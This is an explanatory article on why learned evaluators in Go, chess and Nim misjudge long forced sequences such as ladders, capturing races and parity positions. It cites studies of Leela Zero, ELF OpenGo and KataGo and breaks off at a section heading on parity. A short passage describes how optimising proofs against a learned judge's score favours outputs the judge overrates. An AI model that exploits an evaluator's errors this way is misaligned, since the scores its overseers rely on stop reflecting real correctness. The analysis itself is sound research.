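# Why learned evaluators fail in long forced sequences where one deviation is fatal

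## Forced sequences and the models that judge them

A ladder is a sequence of moves in the board game Go in which one player chases a group of the other's stones across the board until the stones run out of room or reach help. It is the clearest example of a *forced sequence*, in which whoever acts next has only one acceptable step, or very few. Long chess combinations are forced sequences too. Mathematical proofs resemble them, and so do some of the jobs that people now give to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task through many actions.

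A *learned evaluator* is a trained model that scores a position, a step or a plan. Learned evaluators have helped Go programs surpass the best human players, yet they misjudge forced sequences that a patient amateur can follow move by move. People have made similar complaints about models that check proofs and models that supervise agents. These failures may share causes or may only look alike. This matters because a fix for one cause may not work for another.

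### One ladder, corner to corner

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. A stone never moves once it is down. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing a large group often decides the game.

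The tutorial *Capturing Stones* gives a good starting position. Letters A to T mark the columns (Go players skip I) and numbers 1 to 19 mark the rows. White has two stones, on D4 and E4, and Black has four around them, on C4, D3, D5 and E3. The white pair has two liberties, E5 and F4. The rest of the board is empty, and it is Black's turn.

Black plays F4, which is atari. White can save the pair only by extending to its last liberty, E5, which gives the group two liberties, E6 and F5. Of the 353 empty points now on the board, only E6 keeps the capture. If Black plays there, White extends to F5 and again has two liberties, so the chase continues. If Black plays F5 instead, White extends to E6 and has three liberties, at D6, E7 and F6, and no single black move can put the group back in atari. A move anywhere else gives White a free turn, which is also enough to reach three liberties.

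In a ladder, Black, the attacker, faces the same choice at every turn. Pandanet's *Ladders*, a lesson on the site of a Go server, gives the rule that the attacker should keep chasing from the side toward which the stones are escaping. White has no more freedom than Black. John Tromp wrote in the mailing-list thread *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson* (2018) that every black move in a ladder cuts White to one liberty, so White has a choice only where the position offers an alternative to extending.

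The stones climb in a staircase toward the opposite corner. The chase takes 57 moves, counting from Black's F4. White's 28th extension is at T18, and Black's 29th stone fills the last liberty at T19, capturing thirty white stones.

If there is one more white stone on the board before the chase begins, at Q15, eleven lines up and eleven across from E4, the first 41 moves are the same as before. On move 42 White extends to P15, which connects to the stone at Q15 and gives the group three liberties. Black cannot give atari, and the chase is over. Worse, Black has spent 21 moves on loosely connected stones, many of which White can now threaten.

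A stone's exact position matters as much as its presence. In a series of Pandanet exercises, a white stone near the path does no harm but breaks the ladder when moved over by one line. In another exercise, a black stone beside the white one makes the ladder work again, until that black stone is moved too. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, list this sensitivity as one of the two things that make Go hard for computers, since adding or removing one stone can decide whether a large group lives and therefore change the final score.

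### What makes such a sequence dangerous

An *only move*, such as Black's E6, is the single move that keeps the result. In a quiet position a player can usually choose among several good moves, and a slightly worse one loses a point or so, but in the middle of a ladder any deviation loses the result.

Longer sequences make this worse. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts a typical game of Go at about 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves at each turn. A ladder from corner to corner therefore takes up more than a third of a normal game, with hardly any room for error.

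The player who errs also has little chance of recovery, though in this respect the ladder is milder than it looks. Pandanet shows a player who has lost stones in a ladder placing a new stone in its path, so that the lost stones threaten to escape. The opponent has to spend a move capturing them, and the first player gets two moves in a row elsewhere. A Black player who has run a ladder into Q15 can hope for no comparable compensation.

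Finally, the result shows only at the end. After forty moves, the ladder that works and the ladder that fails differ only by one stone at Q15, which the fight has not yet reached. A model scoring the position at that point has to connect the fight with that stone. Otherwise it gives both boards about the same score and is badly wrong about one of them.

Most moves in most games are nothing like this, so we learn little from averages. A *critical step* is a step at which a wrong choice changes the final result. Tian and Zhu trained a network to predict the moves of human players and gained only about two percentage points of accuracy over earlier work. Yet their network won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program on a heavy search setting, while the earlier network won 11.0%. They had also changed the training data and the training method, so the higher win rate may not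 be due to the accuracy gain alone. Still, Tian and Zhu sensibly concluded from a related result that "some moves are much more critical than others", and suggested that a network may predict most regular moves correctly and lose the game on one or two.

### Judging wrongly and playing wrongly

An *evaluation error* is a wrong judgement of how a sequence will turn out, before it starts or while it runs. An *execution error* is a wrong step in a sequence that the player could have completed.

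Black makes an evaluation error by starting the chase when White has a stone on Q15, even though each of the 21 black moves can be a textbook atari. On a clear board, Black makes an execution error if it starts the chase and then plays F5 instead of E6. White can also misjudge the position by running from a ladder that works. Each extension adds one more stone to the eventual capture, so White can lose thirty stones when it could have given up two at once.

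The distinction matters most to anyone who designs a test. If a researcher compares a program's moves, one at a time, with the standard chasing move, Black's run into Q15 gets a perfect score. Recording only the program's forecast of who wins the ladder would miss a program that forecasts correctly and then chases from the wrong side.

An evaluation error can cause an execution error. A program that chooses moves by scoring the resulting positions will play F5 if it overrates Black's position after that move. The two terms describe what went wrong in the sequence without specifying the cause inside the program.

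### Networks and search

Game programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Modern versions replace the hand-written evaluation function with neural networks.

A *value network* takes a position and outputs the expected result, usually as one side's chance of winning. For AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, Silver and colleagues let the program play against itself, took 30 million positions from as many different games, and trained a network to predict the winner of each. The network learned who wins when AlphaGo's move-choosing network plays both sides, which approximates who would win under perfect play. If the move-choosing network misplays a ladder, the training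 data includes the result of the misplayed game. Training also minimised the average squared error over all positions, so the value network can keep misjudging a rare kind of position without raising the average much. David Wu, who created the open-source program KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a whole game gives plenty of feedback about individual moves but only one signal about who won, so the part of the network that predicts the winner learns more slowly and from noisier data.

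A *policy network* gives each possible move a probability. AlphaGo's learned from 30 million positions in human games, and it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time on games outside the training set. A high probability from a network trained this way means that strong players tend to play that move in similar positions, not that the move wins. The successor program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and used a single network to output both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders much later in training than other basic ideas, since human beginners learn them early.

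*Tree search* means trying out moves and replies before choosing. Classical chess programs examined every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Go has too many moves for that. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples the possibilities and deliberately leaves moves out. In AlphaGo Zero's version, each pass through the tree, or *visit*, starts at the current position and follows moves that the network rates as probable or that have scored well so far. At the end of the line, the program adds one new position, has the network score it, and averages the score into every move along the way. It prefers to play the moves with the most visits. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had a rating of 3,055, and with search the program reached 5,185.

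Search can struggle to correct a misjudged ladder because the line is so deep, even though it hardly branches. A participant in the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, about the program Leela Zero, estimated that a ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves to read, and wondered whether the program would need at least that many visits, or more if it spent some on other variations. If each visit adds one new position, the program does need about that many, unless the network recognises the outcome partway. The network's move probabilities also guide where the visits go, so a move with a low probability may get very few.

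### Judges outside games, and exact checkers

For proofs and agents' tasks, which have no board, developers use two other kinds of learned evaluator. A *step-scoring model* reads a problem and a partial solution and gives each step a score. Depending on how the model was trained, the score estimates either whether the step is correct or whether the solution will still come out right from that point. The second estimate is closer to what a value network produces. The two can differ because a wrong step can still lead to the right answer by luck, and a correct step may bring the solution no closer to it.

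The alternative is a *language model used as judge*. A developer gives a general language model grading instructions and either a solution or an action that an agent is about to take, and the model writes a verdict. This method is popular because it takes no special training and works on nearly any kind of text. Without special training, though, the verdict depends on what the model has already learned about the subject.

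An *exact checker* decides correctness by rule and uses no learned judgement. Chess has endgame tables, which list the true result of every position with few enough pieces. Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from what came before. Parts of Go have exact checkers too. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compared KataGo's play with that of an optimal solver on a special class of endgame puzzles. For ordinary ladders, a short search program is enough. Tian and Zhu added one to their player, and KataGo's technical paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), lists ladder results among the network's inputs, alongside the stones.

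Even when a learned evaluator is right, it gives a probability rather than a definite result. Wu gives the example of Go on a 9 by 9 board, where KataGo often gives one side a 70% chance of winning. If the position were solved, the evaluation would be exact, so the 70% only reflects the program's uncertainty. The same applies to a ladder, which either works or does not.

### Four tasks compared

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses the classic "Greek gift" sacrifice, in which White's bishop takes the pawn on h7 with check, the king takes the bishop, and White's knight jumps to g5 with another check. Before any calculation the position looks nearly level, with equal material and perhaps a little more space for White. Searching the replies shows that White checkmates or wins material in every line. If White has overlooked one good reply, White has lost a bishop for a pawn.

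For agents, the matching danger is an *irreversible action*, one whose effects the agent cannot undo with the means it has. The standard example is deleting the only copy of a database, and a more ordinary one is sending an email.

| Task | Who or what forces the steps | How long it runs | Can anyone repair an error? | Does an exact checker exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder in Go | The opponent, who leaves one useful reply | Up to about 60 moves | Hardly: one atari from the wrong side frees the group | Yes, a short search program for ordinary ladders |
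| Chess combination | The opponent, through checks, captures and threats | From a few moves to a few dozen | Seldom, since the attacker has often given up material | In part: full search of short lines, and endgame tables once few pieces remain |
| Proof | Logic: each step must follow from earlier ones | From a few lines to many thousands of formal steps | Yes, if someone notices it; otherwise whatever rests on it fails | Yes for proofs in a language such as Lean, no for ordinary prose |
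| Agent's task | The goal and the state of the systems involved | From a few actions to thousands | Often, but not after an irreversible action | Seldom for the whole task; software tests cover parts of it |

Proofs and agents' tasks fit the definition of a forced sequence only loosely. A mathematician usually has many valid next lines, but a single invalid one can ruin the proof. An agent can do most of its work in any sensible order, and its few critical steps are separated by long stretches in which a mistake isn't fatal. Results about ladders apply to such tasks only where the same cause of failure is present.

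The largest difference between Go and work on proofs or file systems is that Go has an opponent. A Go player who notices that a program misreads some kind of position can steer toward it in every game, so a weakness that ordinary play would expose once in a thousand games turns up whenever the opponent wants it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues describe a program that other researchers designed to find KataGo's weaknesses. It had a success rate above 90%, even though KataGo is far stronger than any human. A proof or a file system has no opponent searching for the judge's weaknesses. Errors occur only as often as the author or the agent happens to make them, so the judge's average accuracy on similar material is a fairer guide to how many it will miss.

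A judge's score stops being a fair guide once people optimise for it. If a developer generates a hundred proofs and keeps the one with the highest score, the selection favours proofs that the judge overrates, even though nobody meant to exploit the judge's errors. Training a model to raise its score favours such proofs even more strongly.

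## Reading a whole ladder in one pass of a network

A value or policy network produces its output in a single *forward pass*, in which the board position goes once through a fixed series of layers. A person reads a ladder by placing imaginary stones one at a time and checking after each whether the chase still works. In the ladder that runs into Q15, the reader finds the decisive fact on move 42, after working through the 41 moves before it. A network has no loop that it can repeat for each move, and it has the same number of layers for a ladder of six moves as for one of sixty.

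A network might fail to read the whole ladder in one pass for two reasons. Information about the stone on Q15 may not travel far enough to reach the corner where the fight starts. Or the information may arrive, but the network may have too few layers to work through so many steps that depend on each other. The two explanations imply different results for bigger networks.

### Distance and dependent steps

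AlphaGo Zero and its open-source imitators, including Leela Zero, use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer recalculates the numbers at each point from those at that point and its eight neighbours, so information spreads one point per layer in every direction. The layers come in pairs called residual blocks. Haoxing Du (2023) points out in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, that information can therefore move at most two points per block.

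Black starts the chase at F4, eleven rows below Q15, so six blocks are enough to connect the two points. Nine blocks connect opposite edges of the board. A 20-block network has more than twice the range required, so if distance were the only problem, going from 20 blocks to 40 would bring no improvement.

Counting steps gives a different answer. If a network played the ladder out internally at one move per layer, it would need at least 57 layers to follow the ladder from corner to corner. Twenty blocks contain only 40 convolutional layers, while 40 blocks contain 80, so the larger network should succeed where the smaller one fails.

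But a network may not need to play the moves out. A straight ladder repeats the same zigzag until it meets a stone, so the outcome depends mostly on which stone it meets first. A participant in the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* (2018) described a rule that a network could learn, which compares the distance to the nearest stone along one diagonal with the distance to the nearest stone of the other colour on the neighbouring diagonal. Others in the thread mentioned the "rule of six", named after the width in points of the diagonal band in which a stone can affect the ladder. A network can examine all the stones in that band at once. It then needs enough layers to cover the distance and a few more for the comparison, however many moves the ladder takes. The comparison becomes unreliable when several stones stand close together in the band.

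### What Leela Zero's networks do

A participant in *How LZ reads out ladders* tested seven of Leela Zero's networks, from an early one with 5 blocks to a late one with 40. The two test boards had the same corner fight but different stones elsewhere. On the first board the ladder works, and White should start it. On the second, black stones near the opposite corner break the ladder, so starting it is a mistake. Each network had 2,000 visits per position.

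| Network | Blocks | Probability of the ladder move when the ladder works | Probability when the ladder is broken | Visits to the ladder move when it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

The probabilities are the networks' outputs before any search. For the first six networks they are nearly the same on both boards, so these networks recognised the shape of a ladder but showed no sign of using the far corner. Only the 40-block network separated the two cases, and it did so completely.

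A high probability for a broken ladder does little harm if search then refutes it. The three smallest networks switched to another move after reading the ladder out. With 10, 15 or 20 blocks, the program read a few steps, scored the position as good for White and stopped, so it chose the losing move. Distance can't explain this, because one of the stones that break the ladder is twelve rows from the ladder move, and ten blocks carry information twenty points.

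The value output could be just as wrong. When the working ladder was one white move short of the capture, network 91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning. Once that move was on the board, it gave White a 100% chance.

Du's study casts doubt on the explanation from dependent steps, though the table seems to support it because success first appears between 20 and 40 blocks. Du tested a 40-block Leela Zero network without search on 50 pairs of boards. One board in each pair had a stone that breaks the ladder, and the other did not. The starting point of the ladder and the position of the breaking stone varied. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaking stone and 3.4% with one.

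To find where in the network this difference arises, Du used activation patching. He ran the network on both boards, copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how far the output shifted. The network keeps 256 numbers for each point on the board, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across all the points. Copying channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the shift from "no breaker" to "breaker". The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

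The network's answer was mostly fixed by its fifth block, about as soon as the information could get there. Du had wondered whether the network searches internally, and found some channels whose activity looked like a ladder being played out, but they had no effect on the ladder move. Channel 118 also stayed almost unchanged when Du shifted a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The channel seems to respond to an obstructing stone in a certain direction whether or not a ladder is heading for it, which is much closer to the diagonal rule than to reading. Du concluded that Leela Zero evaluates ladders with simple heuristics.

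If the 40-block network works out the ladder's outcome in five blocks, the extra 20 blocks probably didn't help by letting it read more moves. The 20-block network had enough layers for the same shortcut but may not have learned it yet. Network 258 is both the larger and the later network, so the forum comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

It is unclear how reliable the shortcut is. A participant in the same forum thread suspected that the large network might favour Black whenever a black stone stood in the upper right, and suggested moving the stone one line at a time until it stopped breaking the ladder. Du's varied positions make the simplest version of that suspicion unlikely. But they compare a ladder-breaking stone with no stone at all, so they don't show what happens when a stone misses the ladder's path by one line.

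Another participant found a failure in a still later network, number 266. White had started the working ladder, and Black had replied with a distant stone that broke it, so White needed to deal with the threatened escape. After 1.3 million visits, the program's top choice was still a local answer to the distant stone, and only three of the visits had tried the escape. When the participant played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances dropped within 2,000 visits. Judging a ladder correctly in one pass evidently didn't guarantee the right judgement a move or two later.

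### Ladders during ELF OpenGo's training

AlphaGo Zero's developers noticed that it learned ladders surprisingly late. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines how a network learns them in more detail. The paper describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The network in the ladder experiment had 20 blocks and learned from about 20 million games against itself.

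For the test, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games containing ladders from a server where Go programs, including an early version of theirs, played each other. They extracted the decisive position from each game, then rotated and reflected it to produce eight versions, or 800 positions in all. Throughout training, they measured how often the program chose the mistaken move.

Training ran for 1.5 million batches of positions. The *learning rate* sets how strongly each batch changes the network, and Tian and colleagues cut it tenfold after 500,000 batches and again after a million. Ladder mistakes became rarer while the rate stayed constant. They became more common after each cut and then rarer again, but never disappeared. The program generally did better with 6,400 visits per move (Tian and colleagues call them rollouts) than with 1,600, but still made mistakes.

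Those 6,400 visits are more than a hundred times the number of moves in the longest straight ladder, so the program could have read any such ladder to the end if it had used them there. In one published example, it started a ladder as Black because its evaluation predicted a gain, the same kind of error as the run into Q15.

The experiment doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary ladders, because Tian and colleagues describe their collection as a test suite of difficult ladder scenarios. It contains 100 distinct situations, since turning a board around adds no new ladder. The eight versions of each situation are still useful, because a convolutional network isn't built to treat a rotated position as the same position. Du found that Leela Zero had learned separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run.

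Tian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that convolutional networks lack the right *inductive bias* for ladders and memorise specific situations instead. An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a network's design, to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolution favours small local shapes that mean the same thing anywhere on the board, whereas a ladder is a long thin pattern in which one distant point can reverse the result. This mismatch would explain why the networks learn ladders slowly. Memorisation fits less well with Du's later finding that one channel in a similar but larger network handled varied starting points and breaking stones.

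The relapses may also have a less specific cause. In their own results, the program's overall strength went up and down a great deal during training, even after the learning rate was cut, and this general instability may account for part of the rise and fall in ladder mistakes. Whatever the cause, testing one snapshot of a network for ladders tells you little about the next snapshot, even when the later one is stronger overall.

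### How hard ladders are in theory

In *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete*, Crâşmaru and Tromp (2001) proved that deciding whether a ladder works is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for ladders would yield a fast method for all of them.

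The proof doesn't show that ladders in ordinary games are hard. It concerns boards of unlimited size, because on a 19-by-19 board a finite (if absurdly large) table could list every answer. It also depends on ladders in which the players have real choices. In *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson*, Tromp notes that the only alternative to extending is capturing, and the proof relies on specially built positions that allow such captures. Tromp suspects that if the attacker must capture the group without losing any stones, the problem becomes much easier and belongs to P, the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of their size. Nobody in the discussion had a proof.

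David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave figures for the same difference in the forum thread *Combinatoric ladder* (2019). A simple program lets the attacker keep giving atari and the defender keep running or capturing, and it counts a line as lost for the attacker once no atari remains. Such a program needs little computation to read a long line that hardly branches. For most ladders, even those that cross the whole board, it has to examine a few hundred to a few thousand positions. Wu then built a ladder in which the defender has six nearly independent branches and can choose how far to run along each. With 10 to 20 choices per branch, there are between 1 million (10⁶) and 64 million (20⁶) combinations. Another player replied with a 177-move ladder by the professional Nakayama Noriyuki, which Wu judged probably harder for a human than the six-branch ladder but much easier for a simple program.

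Length could matter more for a network than for the program, because a network has a fixed number of layers, while the program can repeat its loop as many times as needed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this difference. Its standard example is a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier gates. A program can find the output with little total work by going through the gates in order. But skipping ahead is difficult, and extra processors help little when each gate depends on the one before it.

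Liu and colleagues ask how wide and how deep a network must be to solve a problem as its input size *N* grows. They call a problem *parallel* if the width can stay below a fixed power of *N* while the depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log *N*, and *inherently serial* otherwise. They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems in P are inherently serial. A network of fixed depth can solve only the problems in a smaller class called TC⁰. Earlier proofs establish this limit for simple feed-forward networks and for transformers, as long as the precision of their numbers is fixed. A shallow network can need exponentially many units to make up for its lack of depth, and Liu and colleagues add that training it would take an exponential amount of data.

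This limit probably doesn't apply to a plain ladder. For each stone in the diagonal band, a network can check in parallel whether the stone would stop the ladder and whether anything nearer to the start would interfere first. The number of layers this takes doesn't depend on the ladder's length, provided each layer has access to the whole board. On ever larger boards, a convolutional network would be limited first by its range. Ladders with captures are more likely to be inherently serial, since a capture changes the board for all later steps.

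The argument by Liu and colleagues concerns the worst cases of a problem. They note that a parallel method may still handle most cases that occur in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. In Go, the diagonal rule is such a method. It fails only on unusual ladders, so relying on it weakens a program little on average, but misreading an unusual ladder is as fatal as misreading any other.

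The theoretical limit applies to a single pass, and both tree search and written reasoning get around it. Liu and colleagues describe Monte Carlo tree search as a way of adding serial computation, and cite experiments with the board game Hex in which programs improved with more search at every level of training and reached perfect play only with search. A language model that writes out intermediate steps also gains depth, because each new word starts another pass that builds on the earlier ones. On four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones at the same total length. So if a language model writes out its reasoning before judging a proof and still overlooks a wrong step, too few layers are a less likely cause than when a value network misjudges a ladder in one pass.

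### Computing the ladder outside the network

The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary program read the ladder and give the network the answer, as the original AlphaGo did. According to the discussion *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, its networks received the usual information about stones and liberties, plus two features from a ladder search that marked moves that capture in a ladder and moves that escape from one. AlphaGo Zero dropped these two features because DeepMind wanted to show that a program could reach the top level without features designed by hand. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed AlphaGo Zero, so their trouble with ladders results partly from that research goal.

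Wu had no such goal and put the ladder search back into KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu accepts that game-specific features are unnecessary for superhuman play given enough computing power, but argues that they still help and shouldn't be discarded lightly. One of KataGo's inputs marks the points where a move catches the opponent in a ladder. Du chose to study Leela Zero partly because KataGo's network receives this information from a program and doesn't have to compute it, which makes its handling of ladders uninteresting.

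The forum position that Leela Zero's network 266 failed on gives some idea of the benefit. KataGo, with a network of only 15 blocks, handled it within 252 visits, while Leela Zero had failed with 1.3 million. This is only one position, and the two programs differ in other ways.

A ladder search establishes only whether a group can escape. The network still has to learn to judge whether capturing the group is worth the moves, and whether the opponent gains more by placing a stone in the ladder's path. The search also works only because someone knew in advance which kind of sequence the network would misjudge and could write a short program for it. Capturing races, in which the result can depend on a single liberty, are harder to handle this way.

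Network designs are also changing. Ju and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's architecture can't handle ladders effectively, and they mix residual blocks with transformer blocks, in which every point can draw on information from every other point in one step. KataGo's developers released version 1.17.0 on 29 July 2026, the first official version to support transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The main training run is to switch to them once enough contributors have upgraded. Transformers remove the limit on how far information can travel in one step, but each pass still has a fixed number of layers. It is unclear whether the new networks still receive the results of the ladder search. If they do, good ladder play by KataGo won't be evidence that a transformer has learned to judge ladders by itself.

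## Capturing races, parity and results that turn on one unit

In a *capturing race*, or semeai, two neighbouring groups of opposite colours are cut off from their allies. Neither has room to live on its own, so each can survive only by capturing the other. A player has to count the deciding facts exactly, but they are usually nearby, whereas a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

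### Four liberties against four

The tutorial *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021) starts with a group of four black stones against a group of four white stones, each with four liberties. Suppose the groups share no liberties and each player can fill the other's without preparation. If Black moves first, Black fills White's last liberty on the seventh move of the race, when Black's own group has one liberty left. If White moves first, White wins in the same way.

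If White has a fifth liberty, Black loses even when moving first, because Black's fourth stone leaves White with one liberty and White's fourth stone, on the eighth move, captures Black.

| Black's liberties | White's liberties | If Black moves first | If White moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Black wins | Black wins |
| 4 | 4 | Black wins | White wins |
| 4 | 5 | White wins | White wins |

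With Black to move, the correct value drops from a certain win in the second row to a certain loss in the third. Further white liberties do not change the result.

A capturing race depends on how many moves it takes to capture each group, which can differ from the group's number of liberties (the empty points next to it). *Counting liberties in Go capturing races* (Nakamura, 2009) shows a white group with three liberties that Black needs four moves to fill, because Black must first protect the attacking stones. Shared liberties complicate the count further, since filling one takes it from both groups. *Race to Capture* (Müller) began a formal theory of these races, and Nakamura gives the rule for the simplest ones. Let Δ be the attacker's lead in unshared liberties and *S* the number of shared ones. The attacker, moving first, wins if Δ is at least *S*. If there are shared liberties and the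 defender has no eye (an enclosed empty space), a lead of *S* − 1 is enough.

When neither side has the lead it needs, both may have to leave the position alone, because whoever fills a shared liberty loses their group. Go players call this *seki*. Niu, Kishimoto and Müller's *Recognizing Seki in Computer Go* gives an example in which a black group has one liberty outside the fight. White can make the position a seki by filling that liberty, but if Black moves first, Black captures four white stones and keeps the territory.

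A capturing race is often decided long before the capture, unlike a ladder, where either player can throw away the result at almost any step. In one of Nakamura's full-board problems, which he thinks could stump strong professionals, the contest ends at Black's move 11, and the moves from there to the capture at move 49 only carry out the result. A player who goes wrong at the start may see no sign of it for dozens of moves, so a test that examines only the moves just before a capture will miss the critical step.

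A neural network adds up many weighted inputs and passes the sums through simple functions, so a small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output. It can represent a sudden jump, but only by putting large weights on exactly the right quantity. Suppose a network has learned only that the side with more liberties tends to win, and moves Black's chances by ten percentage points per liberty. With Black to move, it gives 50% for four liberties against four and 40% for four against five, where the correct values are 100% and 0%. It gives a reasonable 90% when Black is four liberties ahead. If most races in the training data are that lopsided, its average error is small and training changes the network little. But players leave lopsided races alone, so the next move matters mostly in close races.

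### Races in the early Monte Carlo programs

Before value networks, the best Go programs judged a position by playing the game out from there many times with largely random moves and counting the wins. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010), in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, report that this method could give each player about a 50% chance in a race that one side had clearly won. Winning a race can take a long run of moves in the right order, which random play seldom finds, and the search tree was often too shallow to resolve the race.

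Strong human players took advantage of this weakness. In 2009 the program Zen lost a race in a corner to a top professional despite a head start of seven stones. MoGo lost another race, and its evaluation changed only after the professional had made the outcome obvious. MoGo's programmers added a rule for the preparatory moves that some races require, but the program still misjudged other simple races.

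Seki was no easier for Go programs. In 2012 Aja Huang and Martin Müller offered other programmers a test set with 20 seki positions on a 9-by-9 board. Coulom (2012), who wrote Crazy Stone, replied that many of the program's correct answers were "probably a bit lucky, because the evaluation is rarely correct".

A modern value network can produce the same 50% because it averages over positions that it fails to tell apart, whereas the early programs averaged over bad play from one position. Better random moves would therefore have helped the early programs but would not help the network.

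### Nim

A rough count helps in a capturing race but not in Nim, which makes Nim the purest case of a result that depends on one unit. Two players start with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The heap sizes, written in binary one under another, determine the winner. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise the player to move wins. Mathematicians call this column-by-column operation *exclusive-or*. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two 1s in each column, so the player to move loses. Adding one counter to the last heap changes the sizes to 001, 010 and 100. Each column now has a single 1, and the player to move wins by removing the extra counter.

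In Nim, hiding one heap removes all information about the winner. Suppose the visible heaps hold at most 7 counters each and the hidden one is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. Exactly one of those eight sizes makes every binary column even, so the player to move loses one time in eight, whatever the visible heaps look like. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) contrasts this with Go and chess, where most of the board usually gives some idea of who is winning. A feature that leaves out a single heap may be useless in Nim, whereas a learner can improve at Go and chess by noticing one useful feature at a time.

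Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents by self-play on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game starts with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game adds heaps of 11 and 13. They compared the networks' judgements with the exact rule.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Positions that the player to move wins |
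|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The last column, which follows from the exclusive-or rule, makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. A program that called every five-heap position a win would also score 90%, so that score doesn't show that the network had learned the rule. The 50% on seven heaps matches what Zhou and Riis would expect from random guessing and is far worse than always answering "win". The training data probably kept the network from learning to always give that answer, since the players alternate and about half the positions in any game belong to the eventual loser.

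The choice of moves is better evidence. On five heaps, the policy network picked a winning move far more often than a random player, but on seven heaps it was barely better than random. In the seven-heap starting position, it gave the moves almost equal probabilities, and search failed to settle on any of the three winning moves after more than 4 million simulations (equivalent to visits).

Even the five-heap agent could fail close to positions that it played correctly. In the starting position it gave 97.9% to the only winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. If two counters are removed from the heap of seven, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine. The network gave 97.4% to taking eight. Its value network correctly scored that move as a loss, but after more than 4 million simulations the winning move had received about nine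 visits. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which can win from the starting position and can do so by memorising a few openings, from an *expert*, which plays correctly in every legal position.

To test whether self-play was at fault, they replaced the two five-heap networks with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy. They chose moves about twice as accurately as the policy network but estimated who would win no better than the value network. Self-play can therefore produce useful training data for this game, and the policy network's difficulty lies in generalising from it.

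In another experiment, each player owned particular heaps, so the best strategy was always to take one counter from one of their own heaps. The networks learned this within ten rounds of training. This result rules out Zhou and Riis's board encoding as the main problem, but it is weaker evidence about the exclusive-or rule, because the changed game is much easier in every way.

Chess has a few positions of this kind, mainly endgames in which the first player to run out of harmless moves loses. Zhou and Riis built one whose pawn moves imitate Nim with heaps of three and two. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave a 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network rated the two moves correctly, giving White a 90.3% chance after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, and search corrected the choice within a few visits.

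Their other chess examples show more general blind spots. In one, the policy network ranked a knight move above a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two, and search found the mate after 15 visits. In another, from a game against the program Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five even after a million visits. Neither position appears to depend on parity, so they offer little evidence about Nim's particular difficulty.

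### Why networks struggle with parity

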